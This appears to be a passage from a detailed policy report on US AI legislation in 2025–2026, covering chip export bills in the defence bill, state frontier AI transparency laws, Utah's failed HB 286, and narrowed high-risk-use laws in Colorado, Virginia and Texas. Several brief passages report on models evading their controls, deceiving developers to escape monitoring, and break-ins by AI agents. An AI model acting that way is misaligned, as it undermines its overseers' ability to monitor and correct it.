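Mast's committee later approved that bill and two others by large margins, according to vote counts from American Compass, a conservative think tank. The duties below come from the versions prepared for the NDAA, which differ in places from those the committee approved.

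| Bill | Main duties | Committee vote, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | No sales of the most advanced AI chips to China and other "countries of concern" for 18 months; licences and congressional review for less advanced ones | 42–2, 21 January |
| Chip Security Act | Location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad | 42–0, 26 March |
| MATCH Act | Limits on selling and servicing chipmaking machines, including Dutch and Japanese ones | 36–8, 22 April |

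The ban is the strongest part of AI OVERWATCH. It covers chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell processors, a generation ahead of the H200. An earlier version would have lasted two years, according to a July news report that the office of Senator Jim Banks reposted as *Tech* (2026). If Trump signed the bill this December and the current, shorter ban started then, it would expire in mid-2028, and he could allow Blackwell sales during his last months in office.

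The congressional review would mainly give legislators notice of sales and a chance to object in public. Commerce would have to send Congress each proposed licence for a less advanced AI chip, and Congress would then have 30 days to block it by enacting a joint resolution, as FDD Action explains. But the president could veto the resolution, so Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to stop a sale he wanted.

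The Chip Security Act would make smuggling harder to hide by imposing a tracking requirement. According to FDD Action, American prosecutors have charged people with diverting more than $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers. The MATCH Act aims to stop China from making its own advanced chips. Its House substitute text, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), begins by stating that AI and similar applications "are transforming military affairs and the balance of power".

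Banks, who leads the Senate effort for AI OVERWATCH, again presented his bill as support for Trump. His office says it "codifies" the president's existing restrictions. This is accurate for Blackwell chips, which the administration was not letting Nvidia sell to China, but the bill would also take away Trump's freedom to reverse that policy. Conservative groups argued similarly in an August letter to House leaders, quoting the administration's AI Action Plan in favour of the three bills (Foundation for American Innovation).

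### Why sponsors use the defence bill

Congressional leaders can deny floor time to a standalone chip bill, but they can't easily deny it to the NDAA, because most defence authorities expire at the end of the year, as Bloomberg Government's *Defense Policy Bill Talks Heat Up in Congress* (2025) noted. Once negotiators agree on a final text, both chambers vote on it as a whole, so a member can't vote against the chip provisions without also voting against a military pay rise.

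The president faces a similar choice. He could veto the bill, but a veto has never kept Congress from passing an NDAA for long. Presidents have vetoed defence bills for six fiscal years since 1979, going by the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), and a defence bill became law each time. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Marketplace in *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump "is going to have to sign" almost anything in the bill, because he needs Congress to raise defence spending and fund the war in Iran. That is probably too strong, since Trump vetoed the fiscal 2021 NDAA, though Congress overrode him.

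The negotiations that get a measure past hostile leaders can also remove it. The chairs and senior minority members of the two Armed Services committees settle most of the final text in private. In 2025 they were Mike Rogers of Alabama, Adam Smith, Roger Wicker and Jack Reed. Roll Call described that year's talks as an "informal conference process". They can remove a provision without a recorded vote, so voters can't tell who removed the GAIN AI Act.

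The chairs of other committees can also block provisions on subjects they oversee. In late 2025 the chairman of the House Financial Services Committee rejected a bipartisan Senate plan to add housing legislation, according to the trade group ASA (2025). That legislation, a priority for Tim Scott, stayed out of the bill. A year later Scott's own committee had a say over the chip bills. A sponsor using this route should therefore approach the relevant committee chairs in both chambers early and try to get matching text into both bills. The GAIN AI Act had the Senate's support but no counterpart in the House text.

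Even a must-pass bill can stall, and any of several disputes unrelated to chips could have stopped the chip provisions in the fiscal 2027 NDAA. In July 2026 Senate Democrats blocked debate on the bill because they opposed the Iran war and the bill's cost. The motion to end debate on taking it up got 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed. A week later the House passed its version by only 216 to 212. House leaders had also arranged to attach stricter voter identification rules to it, according to Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*.

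### Which text contained the chip bills

In July, the three chip bills were in a manager's amendment, a package of changes that the NDAA's managers intended to offer on the Senate floor, and the Senate had not yet agreed to debate the NDAA. Some reports gave the impression that the bills were already in the NDAA, and Banks's office announced that he had "secured" AI OVERWATCH in it. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the bill passed by the full House with one passed only by a Senate committee.

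The House-passed bill probably lacked at least some of the provisions. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, had offered a chip security amendment to the House Rules Committee's print of the bill, but it began with an assessment of possible tracking methods. A month after the House vote, the conservative groups were still asking House leaders, in their letter, to accept the provisions in the Senate amendment.

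The negotiators appear to have settled the matter in December. Faisal (2026), relaying Bloomberg's reporting in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, wrote that Scott approved adding all three bills on 3 December and that his was the last approval needed. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico, more cautiously described Scott as signalling support for measures that committee members wanted included. The compromise text was due within days. Both chambers must still pass it and Trump must sign it before any of the three bills becomes law, which the GAIN AI Act never did.

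The negotiators had also softened the MATCH Act. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, would need American permission to service restricted machines in China. An earlier version would have banned this work. Allied governments would have 150 days to align their controls.

### Nvidia changes its position

Nvidia was still fighting the bills in September 2026, when Mills (2026) reported in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that it and its rival AMD were lobbying the administration to remove or weaken the chip provisions. In November, the columnist Tiahrt (2026) argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* that the defence bill should not harm the AI chip industry.

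By then Nvidia was in a much weaker position. Marketplace reported that Huang had resigned in November over an affair with a suspected Chinese spy and that the company reinstated him 11 days later. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to close a loophole in its chip controls, the first policy response to the scandal (Dille, 2026, *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*). Two weeks later, just before Huang was due to testify to Congress, Nvidia expanded its own export control programmes. It said foreign cloud companies that rent out its chips would have to use software that can track the chips for American audits.

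At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang acknowledged that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China. Banks said that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill the year before, then asked, "and now you're saying you're for it?" Huang replied that he did not recall the comment. If Nvidia has dropped its opposition, it may be partly because it has less to lose. The company had stopped selling licensed H200s and told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it still earned $2.4 billion there in the latest quarter from less advanced chips.

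The July report on Banks's website noted that the administration had not stated a view on the three bills. A month later, *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* (Chalfant, 2026) listed the White House among the bills' opponents. Both accounts can be true if officials objected privately. Public silence would have helped the sponsors, since a Republican could support the bills without openly defying the president.

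Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, estimated a chance of up to 65% that at least a couple of the measures would pass. He expected Trump to bargain over them.

The scandal and Nvidia's shrinking business in China may best explain why the 2026 bills got so much closer to the final text. The security argument was much the same in both years, and the sponsors were asking for more in 2026, since a ban on Blackwell sales is stricter than a rule about who may buy first. A drafter can't plan for a scandal or a company's falling sales, but Banks and his allies had text that House committees had already approved, and they were ready to use the NDAA when the opposition weakened.

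## Transparency, incident reports and audits for frontier developers

Frontier AI laws, unlike chip export controls, put safety duties on the American companies that lead the field. They typically require a company to publish a plan for preventing catastrophes, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. California, New York and Illinois, where Democrats hold the governorship and both legislative chambers, have passed such laws. In Utah, a Republican's version cleared its committee in January 2026 with no votes against it but had failed by early March.

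### The California and New York laws

In September 2025, Newsom signed California's SB 53, which lets companies choose their own precautions. A year earlier, he had vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047. It would have made companies build a shutdown mechanism into their models, according to Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*, a newsletter article that favours frontier laws.

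The law covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million, which leaves out nearly all start-ups. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk of a model helping to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The companies must follow their framework and may not make materially false statements about the risks. They have 15 days to report a serious safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it puts someone in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

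Letting companies write their own plans keeps the law from going out of date. The American Enterprise Institute calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. But a company can write an undemanding plan and comply with it fully. The leading labs had already published safety policies voluntarily, so the main change is that a lab now breaks the law if it ignores its own policy. Model Republic, an advocate and not a regulator, has accused Google and OpenAI of ignoring theirs. If the accusation is right, SB 53 will do little until the attorney general takes a company to court.

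New York's RAISE Act lost more on its way to becoming law. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Hochul negotiated amendments that brought the bill close to SB 53, and signed it that December. The amendments cut the maximum fine to $3 million and removed the ban on unsafe releases, the only duty in the bill that could have kept a dangerous model off the market. According to Model Republic, even David Sacks spoke well of Hochul for following California instead of adding a different set of rules.

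Utah's HB 286 followed California too, and the three measures are easy to compare.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Utah's HB 286, as amended in committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | In force since January 2026 | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Died in March 2026 |
| Computing threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Annual revenue test for the main duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
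| Published plan for catastrophic risks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Published plan for child safety | No | No | Yes |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

### Audits in Illinois and whistleblowers in Connecticut

Illinois enacted a law in 2026 that adds an outside audit to the California and New York model. Unlike the audits promised in the White House accord, this one is compulsory. The audit partly makes up for the weakness of plans that companies write themselves, because someone outside the company checks whether it did what it promised. State attorneys general have few staff who could do this checking.

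If a company's plan is undemanding, an auditor will find that the company complied with it. The company may also withhold documents or choose an auditor that has reason to be lenient because it wants to be hired again. A law that requires audits should therefore specify what auditors may see, who receives their findings and how they will stay independent. These provisions will probably attract the most lobbying.

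Connecticut protects whistleblowers at frontier developers but has not enacted the other duties. Whistleblower protection costs companies little because it doesn't require them to write a plan or pay an auditor. It is useful because employees are often the only people who know that a lab skipped a test or ignored a warning. A required safety plan would make it more useful, since an employee could then point to a specific promise the company had broken, which is much easier than persuading officials that a technical decision was dangerous.

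### What Utah's HB 286 would have required

Doug Fiefia, a former Google employee, published HB 286 on 19 January 2026. Eight days later, a House committee adopted a substitute text, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026).

The law's 10^26 threshold included the computing power a developer used to modify a model after its original training, so a company couldn't escape the law by splitting the work into stages. The revenue test included the revenue of affiliated companies, which would have covered a small lab owned by a large firm. Universities were exempt when they used frontier models only for academic research.

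Each large developer would have had to publish a "public safety plan" for catastrophic risks. The plan would have described how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, how it responds if so, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it secures unreleased models. It would also have covered the risks of using a model inside the company, including the risk that the model evades its controls. A company could have weakened its plan, but it would have had to publish the change within 30 days and justify it. Before releasing a new frontier model, it would have had to publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results.

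The rules on internal use are especially important for catastrophic risk because labs use their most capable models before anyone else can, and a law that applies only at release does not cover that period. HB 286 would have made large developers send the state a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use every three months, unless the state agreed to a different schedule.

The main addition to California's model was the "child protection plan", which applied to companies running chatbots that had at least a million monthly users and that minors were likely to use. The plan had to explain how the company would keep the chatbot from injuring a child or causing severe emotional distress, but the company could decide which safeguards to use. The bill's test, taken from the law on human conduct, was whether the same behaviour by a person would count as intentional or reckless.

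A developer had to report a safety incident to Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer also had to tell the police or another public safety agency within 24 hours. Reportable incidents included the theft of a model's weights and cases where a developer lost control of a model that then injured someone. They also included a model deceiving its own developer to escape monitoring, if this happened outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increased catastrophic risk. None of the chatbot laws in Republican states covers incidents like these.

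The penalty was capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, though some accounts omit the higher limit. For the smallest company covered, with annual revenue of $500 million, those fines would be 0.2% and 0.6% of a year's revenue. The attorney general would have had to bring the case, and the money would have gone into an account for enforcing the law, including hiring technical experts.

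Under the bill's whistleblower protections, an employee punished for reporting a danger could sue to get the job back, with double back pay and legal costs. Large developers also had to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and update the employee every month on the investigation. Employers could recover their own legal costs if a claim was baseless. According to Model Republic, the whistleblower protections were broader than California's.

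Fiefia had tried to make the bill acceptable. He told the committee he had already removed a mandatory outside audit and a provision on safety protocol standards, according to the Standard-Examiner's *Utah bill requires AI companies to share safety plans for children*. Companies could redact trade secrets and information that might harm national security. If Washington adopted equivalent or stricter reporting rules, Utah's AI office could create alternative ways to comply, an idea California had also used. The estimated cost to the state was also small, at $105,000 a year plus a one-time $54,800, according to the Utah Legislature's *Fiscal Note 1st Sub. H.B. 286* (2026).

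### How HB 286 died in the House

The committee approved the bill on 27 January by 8 votes to 0, with two members absent. Fiefia himself was one of the eight. Most of the witnesses came from parents' and child safety groups, according to the Utah Legislature's *Minutes of the House Economic Development and Workforce Services Standing Committee* (2026). The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt helped present the bill. The only opponents who testified were from TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, and the Abundance Institute, a Utah think tank that favours light regulation.

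HB 286 reached the House floor on 5 February. Fiefia told members about Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian whose family says ChatGPT encouraged his suicide. The Republican majority leader, Casey Snider, then moved to "circle" the bill, which postpones it without a vote.

The White House memo can't have caused the original delay to Utah's AI transparency bill. The House circled the bill on 5 February, according to the action log in PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), and the memo is dated 12 February. UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* reverses this order, placing the memo a few days before Snider's motion.

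Axios' *Scoop*, which revealed the memo, reported that White House officials had spent the previous two weeks urging Fiefia not to move the bill forward. Some of those conversations may have taken place before the floor session, so they might have influenced what happened there. The memo probably also helps explain why the House never returned to the bill.

The White House's *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026) is a single sentence. It calls HB 286 "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda", without naming a legal problem or an objectionable clause. A source told Axios that a White House official had said Fiefia, the bill's sponsor, could do nothing to satisfy him. Fiefia could not respond in the usual way, by narrowing the bill, because he could not know which duty to cut.

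The House sent HB 286 back to its Rules Committee on 3 March. The bill never reached the Senate, and when the session ended three days later, the House filed it among the bills that had not passed (BillTrack50, 2026).

Accounts that HB 286 failed in the Senate may stem from confusion with HB 438, Fiefia's bill on companion chatbots. The House passed HB 438 by 68 votes to 1, and the Senate rejected it by 15 to 12 on 5 March, according to PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026). The White House memo may have added to the confusion, because officials addressed it to the Senate majority leader, Kirk Cullimore, while HB 286 was still in the House.

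### The objections in Utah

Cullimore had doubts about HB 286 three weeks before he received the memo. He told the Deseret News (2026) that Utah had always had a "super light touch" on AI development, and that the bill might influence how companies build future models. He also thought it could conflict with the intent of Trump's December order. He said the bill needed work, but he didn't consider it dead on arrival.

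Fiefia responded to this kind of criticism by saying that companies would only have to describe their precautions and report incidents. He was right about the bill's text, which didn't prescribe any method of training or testing. Cullimore's concern still has some basis, because a company that must publish its risk assessments may change a model to avoid embarrassing results, though supporters would consider that a benefit.

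Republican leaders also worried that rules on development would drive companies to countries with laxer laws (Cabrera, 2026, *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations*). This is a weak argument against HB 286. The companies the bill covered already had nearly the same duties in California, so a Utah law would have given them little extra reason to leave.

The national security objection is harder to assess because nobody spelled it out. KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026) reports that Senator Michael McKell, who was carrying the bill in the Senate, said the White House had raised such concerns, but he did not explain them when asked. Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies doubted that the concerns were sincere, pointing out that Sacks had pushed harder than anyone to loosen controls on selling Nvidia chips to China.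 One plausible concern is that a published safety plan could reveal to an attacker which dangers a lab tests for, but the bill's redaction clause dealt with that.

Kevin Frazier of the Abundance Institute objected more broadly to both of Fiefia's bills. He told the Deseret News that legislators were relying on "speculative fears" and the experience of a few unrepresentative users, and that limits on what a chatbot may tell people could violate the First Amendment. The objection to limits on speech is stronger against the chatbot bill, which restricted content, than against HB 286, where an objection to compelled speech would be more natural.

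A January poll found that more than 90% of Utah voters supported every component of Fiefia's bill, HB 286. But two advocacy groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, commissioned the poll, and the Secure AI Project's policy director helped present the bill to the committee. Asking about one popular-sounding duty at a time also tends to produce high numbers. Even if true support was much lower, most voters probably favored the bill, which never got a floor vote.

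### Fiefia's primary and Governor Cox's letter

After opposing the White House, Fiefia defeated Daniel McCay, a long-serving Republican state senator, in the June 2026 primary. He won by 7,038 votes to 3,088, or 69.5% to 30.5%, according to the State of Utah's *June 23, 2026 Primary Election Statewide Canvass* (2026). Fiefia had campaigned against the money that AI companies' allies were spending on elections. After the primary, he said he would keep working on AI policy in the Senate, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

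The result suggests that a Republican legislator can defy the administration on AI and still win a primary easily, which should reassure colleagues who fear a challenge from the right. It doesn't establish what voters thought of HB 286, because only about 10,000 people voted and they may have had other reasons to reject McCay. Stuart Adams, the president of the state Senate, also lost his primary that day, with 34.1% of the vote in a three-way race, so Republican voters in Utah may simply have been tired of their senators.

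Governor Spencer Cox also moved closer to Fiefia's position during the year. In February, a week after the memo, he said that regulation "should be left to the states". But his example was companies selling sexualised chatbots to children, and he contrasted this with developing a model to compete with China. This resembles Cullimore's distinction between using AI and developing it, and it offered little support for the catastrophic risk half of HB 286.

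On 14 September, Cox published a letter calling for a national framework to keep AI "human-guided" and "human-controlled" (Huntsman, 2026, *Governor Cox Calls On AI Framework*). This time, Gehrke reported, he wanted mandatory safety reports and whistleblower protection, which had both been central to HB 286. He was asking Congress to act, so the letter doesn't commit him to signing a state bill, but it makes it harder for him to object to those requirements if Utah legislators send him one.

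### The federal FRONTIER Act

Some Republicans in Congress already support these duties. On 23 July 2026 Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which would require frontier developers to produce transparency reports and undergo independent audits. Its five original co-sponsors included Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, and Lori Trahan. According to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, the bill came out of the broader Great American AI Act, whose freeze on state laws had drawn much of the opposition.

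A bipartisan bill from Obernolte and Franklin would give AI developers duties that depend on their size. These include model cards (documents describing a model and how its developer tested it), risk management plans, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Franklin said the bill covers only the "handful of companies" building the most powerful models.

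The FRONTIER Act bases its coverage on what a company spends on AI research and development, while California and Utah legislators used revenue. A lab that has raised billions but has no product to sell could train a very powerful model without reaching a $500 million revenue threshold. Spending is probably the better measure of who can create a catastrophic risk, although companies have some freedom in deciding what to count as research.

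The bill's sponsors present it partly as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules. This may explain why Republicans in Congress sponsored an audit requirement that Fiefia had dropped in Utah before his first hearing. A company that faces three or more state laws could benefit from a single federal law that replaces them, even a fairly strict one, whereas a Utah law would have added one more. Republicans who accept an audit requirement may therefore still object to a state imposing it.

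For people worried about catastrophic risk, the value of the trade depends on how much state law the federal bill would displace. A national audit requirement would be a clear gain over California's law, which has none, but would add less in Illinois, which already has one. A federal standard that stopped states from adding duties could also become outdated quickly. California's approach to incident reporting is a more cautious model. The state can accept a federal rule in place of its own, but it decides whether the federal rule is good enough.

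The FRONTIER Act had not cleared committee by late August. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was pressing for a September markup, in which the committee would amend the bill and vote on it. After an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, he also wanted to add language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). If the bill lapses with this Congress and its sponsors reintroduce it, Trahan will be in the majority and Obernolte in the minority, which could lead to stricter duties or less preemption.

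### Why only Democratic states have passed these laws

White House pressure is the most obvious explanation. It works mainly on Republicans, who need the president's goodwill and may fear a primary challenger with his support. Newsom and Hochul had little to lose by ignoring him. In Utah, the White House applied pressure directly, and the state House stopped work on a bill that its committee had approved unanimously.

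Pressure from the administration probably turned reluctance into refusal in Utah, but it does not explain everything. Cullimore had reservations before the memo arrived, although Trump's December order had already influenced him. Tennessee's HB 1898 failed in the state Senate even though the White House had helped to amend it. And no Republican state passed a frontier law in 2025, when the administration had not yet started lobbying against individual state bills.

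Company opposition explains less. TechNet testified against HB 286, but technology companies also lobby in California and New York, where frontier laws passed. Complying in Utah would also have cost little extra for a company that had already written a plan for California.

Election spending could affect Republican legislators more. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by technology investors and executives, has endorsed 18 Republican candidates for state legislatures in eight states, including Utah, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026). So far there is little sign that politicians lose their seats for supporting a frontier law. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act and was the fund's main target, narrowly lost a Democratic primary for Congress in New York, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the same law.

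Another explanation is that catastrophic risk has no visible victims. Parents can tell a committee what a chatbot said to their child, but nobody can testify about a biological attack that hasn't happened. This makes frontier bills harder to pass everywhere, so it can't by itself explain a difference between the parties. California and New York passed their laws without such victims. Fiefia built his case around a victim, Adam Raine, and his bill still stalled. His chatbot bill, which had an even closer connection to bereaved families, lost on the Senate floor.

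How much the lack of victims matters may depend on how legislators already view regulation. Those who think the state should supervise powerful companies may act on expert warnings, while those who start with a presumption against regulation will want to see the harm first. If so, the 2026 break-ins to computer systems by AI agents could change more legislators' votes in Republican states than in Democratic ones. Cox's change of position between February and September fits this, but he is only one governor.

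Utah's distinction between developing AI and using it seems to explain more of the pattern. The state has been willing to regulate use, requiring businesses to disclose when customers are dealing with AI and restricting mental health chatbots. That approach doesn't suit catastrophic risk well, because many of the decisions that create the risk are made during development. A legislature that refuses to regulate development will reject most frontier bills even if the White House takes no position on them.

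Utah's short legislative session made HB 286 easier to stop. The regular session lasts only 45 days, and the bill spent almost four weeks of it on hold on the House floor. Leaders could let it expire without anyone voting against child safety. California's legislature meets for most of the year, which gives a sponsor more time to negotiate and makes delay less useful to opponents.

A sponsor in a Republican state could respond by introducing the duties separately. Whistleblower protection is a good place to start because it doesn't require a company to change how it builds a model, and Connecticut has passed it without requiring safety plans. Cox has endorsed the idea, at least for a federal law. A whistleblower bill would do less than HB 286, since the state would receive no plans or regular reports, but opponents would have fewer reasons to call it a rule on AI development.

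## Broad duties on high-risk uses, and how they are narrowed

Laws on high-risk uses apply when AI helps decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical treatment. They require the system's developer, and the business or agency that uses it (the "deployer"), to look for harm in advance and reduce it. Legislators usually have discrimination in mind. Nearly all such bills failed in 2025, as the earlier counts showed, and the few that got further were vetoed or lost most of their duties.

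### The Colorado model

In 2024, the Colorado General Assembly passed the first comprehensive law of this type, SB 24-205, *Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems*. It defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful differential "treatment or impact", so an employer could be responsible for software that marked down older applicants even if nobody had intended it to.

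Deployers had to assess each high-risk system every year and tell the attorney general within 90 days if they found that one had discriminated, according to a staff summary for the New Mexico Legislature. Only the attorney general could enforce the law. A company that carried out its other duties would be presumed to have taken reasonable care.

The argument for preventive duties is that victims seldom have evidence. A rejected tenant usually doesn't know that software scored her, and she can't compare her score with anyone else's, though the developer and the landlord can. The argument against these duties is that they reach too far, because a firm that only buys hiring software has to do paperwork about a product it didn't build and may not understand.

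Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, shared the second concern. Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) reported that he signed the bill "with reservations" and asked the industry to help "fine tune the provisions" before it took effect. In his signing statement, he complained of a "complex compliance regime", as the law firm Seyfarth noted.

### Virginia's veto

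In February 2025 Virginia's legislature, where Democrats had slim majorities, passed a similar bill, HB 2094. The bill would have required developers to disclose their systems' risks and limits and try to prevent discrimination, according to IAPP's *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill*. Deployers would have needed a risk management plan, or could have followed a framework that industry already supported. *Veto of Virginia AI Bill Raises Questions* (Levi and Ridgway, 2025) lists employment, lending, health care, housing and insurance among the decisions the bill covered.

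Observers considered the bill friendlier to business than Colorado's law, according to Davis Polk's *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill targeting “algorithmic discrimination”* (2025), but Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it on 24 March. It had passed both chambers only narrowly, as Baker Botts' *Virginia Governor Vetoes High-Risk AI Regulation Bill* noted, so supporters had little hope of the two-thirds majorities needed to override him. The House sustained the veto on 2 April, according to the bill tracker Plural (2025).

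Youngkin vetoed the bill mainly because of the burden on business. In a statement quoted by CIO Dive, he said that government should enable innovators and that the bill would eliminate jobs in the state. He thought its requirements would fall hardest on start-ups and would soon be outdated. The National Law Review's *Virginia’s Governor Vetos AI Bill* (2025) put the compliance cost for AI developers at nearly $30 million. If that was the total for the whole industry, it was modest, and the objection depends on how much small firms would have paid, which an exemption for them could have addressed.

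The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), which had asked Youngkin for the veto a month earlier, made an argument that is harder to address by rewording a bill. It wanted lawmakers to rely on existing laws first and add new ones only where those fell short. The Chamber had a point, since discrimination in hiring and housing is already illegal, but a victim who doesn't know that software was involved can't easily use those laws.

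Virginia Governor Youngkin's *Governor's Veto* also cites his executive order on AI, which set safeguards for the state's executive branch. Texas legislators soon took the same approach, keeping rules for government but dropping most of those for companies.

### Texas rewrites its own bill

Representative Giovanni Capriglione, a Texas Republican, filed HB 1709 in late 2024. His draft included most of Colorado's duties and added several bans. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, objected in *Proposed artificial intelligence legislation would drive innovation out of Texas* that it would cover any AI tool used in fields such as hiring, whatever the tool's influence. The filed text, the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 1709*, was narrower and treated a system as high-risk only if it outweighed every other factor in the decision. It also exempted every small business under the federal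 definition, which covers the great majority of American firms.

Capriglione replaced the draft in March 2025 with a much slimmer bill, HB 149. *The revised guide to TRAIGA 2.0, the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*, from the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI rules, attributes the change to Trump's return to office. According to the guide, technology companies then pushed harder against all AI rules, and Republican colleagues turned against the bill. The timing fits that account, but Capriglione described a difference in approach, telling IAPP for *Governor signs Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* that Colorado's law regulates high-risk uses while his responds to harm from misuse.

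The most important change replaced the draft's duty to use "reasonable care" against foreseeable discrimination with a test of intent. Under the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, a company breaks the law only if it develops or deploys a system "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate", and an unequal effect on a protected group is not enough to prove that intent. Banks that comply with banking law automatically comply with this rule, and insurers already subject to rules on unfair discrimination are exempt. One clause still presumes that a defendant used "reasonable care as required under this chapter", although the chapter no longer requires reasonable care.

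Legislators narrowed the bans in a similar way. The draft prohibited anyone from using AI for social scoring, meaning rating people by their behaviour or personal traits, while the enacted law prohibits only government bodies from doing so. The draft also banned manipulative techniques that had the "objective or the effect" of distorting someone's behaviour and were likely to cause significant harm. The law instead bans systems intended to encourage self-harm, violence or crime, so it probably doesn't cover a chatbot that encourages suicide because its safeguards failed.

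The draft also banned any system "capable of producing" child abuse images or illegal deepfakes. Few developers of image generators could have guaranteed compliance, and Tennessee's SB 1700 had the same problem. HB 149 covers only systems built or distributed with the "sole intent" of producing such material, so it does not cover a general-purpose generator with poor filters. It adds a ban on intentionally offering chatbots that imitate a child in sexual conversations.

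Only the attorney general can sue under HB 149. Other state agencies can punish their licence holders only after a finding of violation and a recommendation from the attorney general. A company accused of a violation has 60 days to cure it, twice as long as in the draft, and pays no fine if it does. The minimum fine for most uncured violations fell from $50,000 to $10,000, though fines for violations that a court considers incurable still run from $80,000 to $200,000.

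The final law is broader than the draft in two respects. It has no exemption for small businesses, and it lets the attorney general demand information after a single complaint through an official website, whereas the draft required reasonable cause. He can ask what data a system was trained on, how the company measures the system's performance and which safeguards it uses. However, the website wasn't due until September 2026, eight months after the law took effect.

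Both versions included a regulatory sandbox, which lets companies test AI systems for up to 36 months without the usual licences. In the enacted version, officials can't punish a participant for breaking a rule the state has waived, but the state can't waive the law's own bans. Participants must report every quarter on performance and on how they are reducing risks. HB 149 doesn't require regular reports from any other private company.

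The House passed HB 149 by 146 votes to 3 and the Senate by 31 to 0. The House then accepted the Senate's amendments by 121 to 17. Governor Greg Abbott signed it in June 2025 while Congress was considering a moratorium on state AI laws. In a statement filed with the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025), he told agencies to protect the state's federal funding if Congress banned enforcement of such laws.

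### How much of the Texas draft survived

The table lists the draft's main duties on private companies and what became of each.

| Duty in HB 1709 | In HB 149? | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Take reasonable care to prevent discrimination | No | A ban on intentional discrimination |
| Give deployers a written report on a system's limits and risks | No | Nothing |
| Keep detailed records of generative AI training data | No | Nothing |
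| Assess each high-risk system every year | No | Nothing in this law |
| Adopt a risk management policy before deployment | No | Following a recognised framework can support a defence |
| Tell people that AI is involved and what factors it uses | Partly | Health care providers must disclose that they use AI |
| Explain a harmful decision and allow an appeal | No | Nothing |
| Report discrimination to the state and those affected | No | Nothing |
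| Fix or withdraw a system that breaks the rules | No | A chance to avoid a penalty by curing the violation |
| Refrain from specified harmful uses | Partly | Bans that mostly depend on intent |

Eight of the ten are gone and two survive in part. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* says "the lingo may be the same" in the Texas bill as in Colorado's, but the obligations are drastically different.

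Suppose a large Texas landlord buys software to screen tenants, and the software systematically scores disabled applicants too low, though nobody designed it to. Under the draft, the developer would have had to warn the landlord of known limitations, and the landlord would have had to analyse the risk of discrimination every year. A rejected applicant could have asked for an explanation and appealed. HB 149 requires none of this. If the applicant complains, the attorney general can investigate, but he has no case under HB 149 without evidence of intent to discriminate. The applicant can still use existing civil rights law if she finds out about the software.

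Most of the remaining reduction in risk comes from the bans on sexual content and the attorney general's power to demand information. The ban on intentional discrimination applies only to conduct that other laws already prohibit, so it adds a penalty and an enforcer without making anything newly illegal. HB 149 gives companies one reason to test their systems, because a company isn't liable for violations it discovers through its own testing. But a company that never tests is also unlikely to create evidence of intent.

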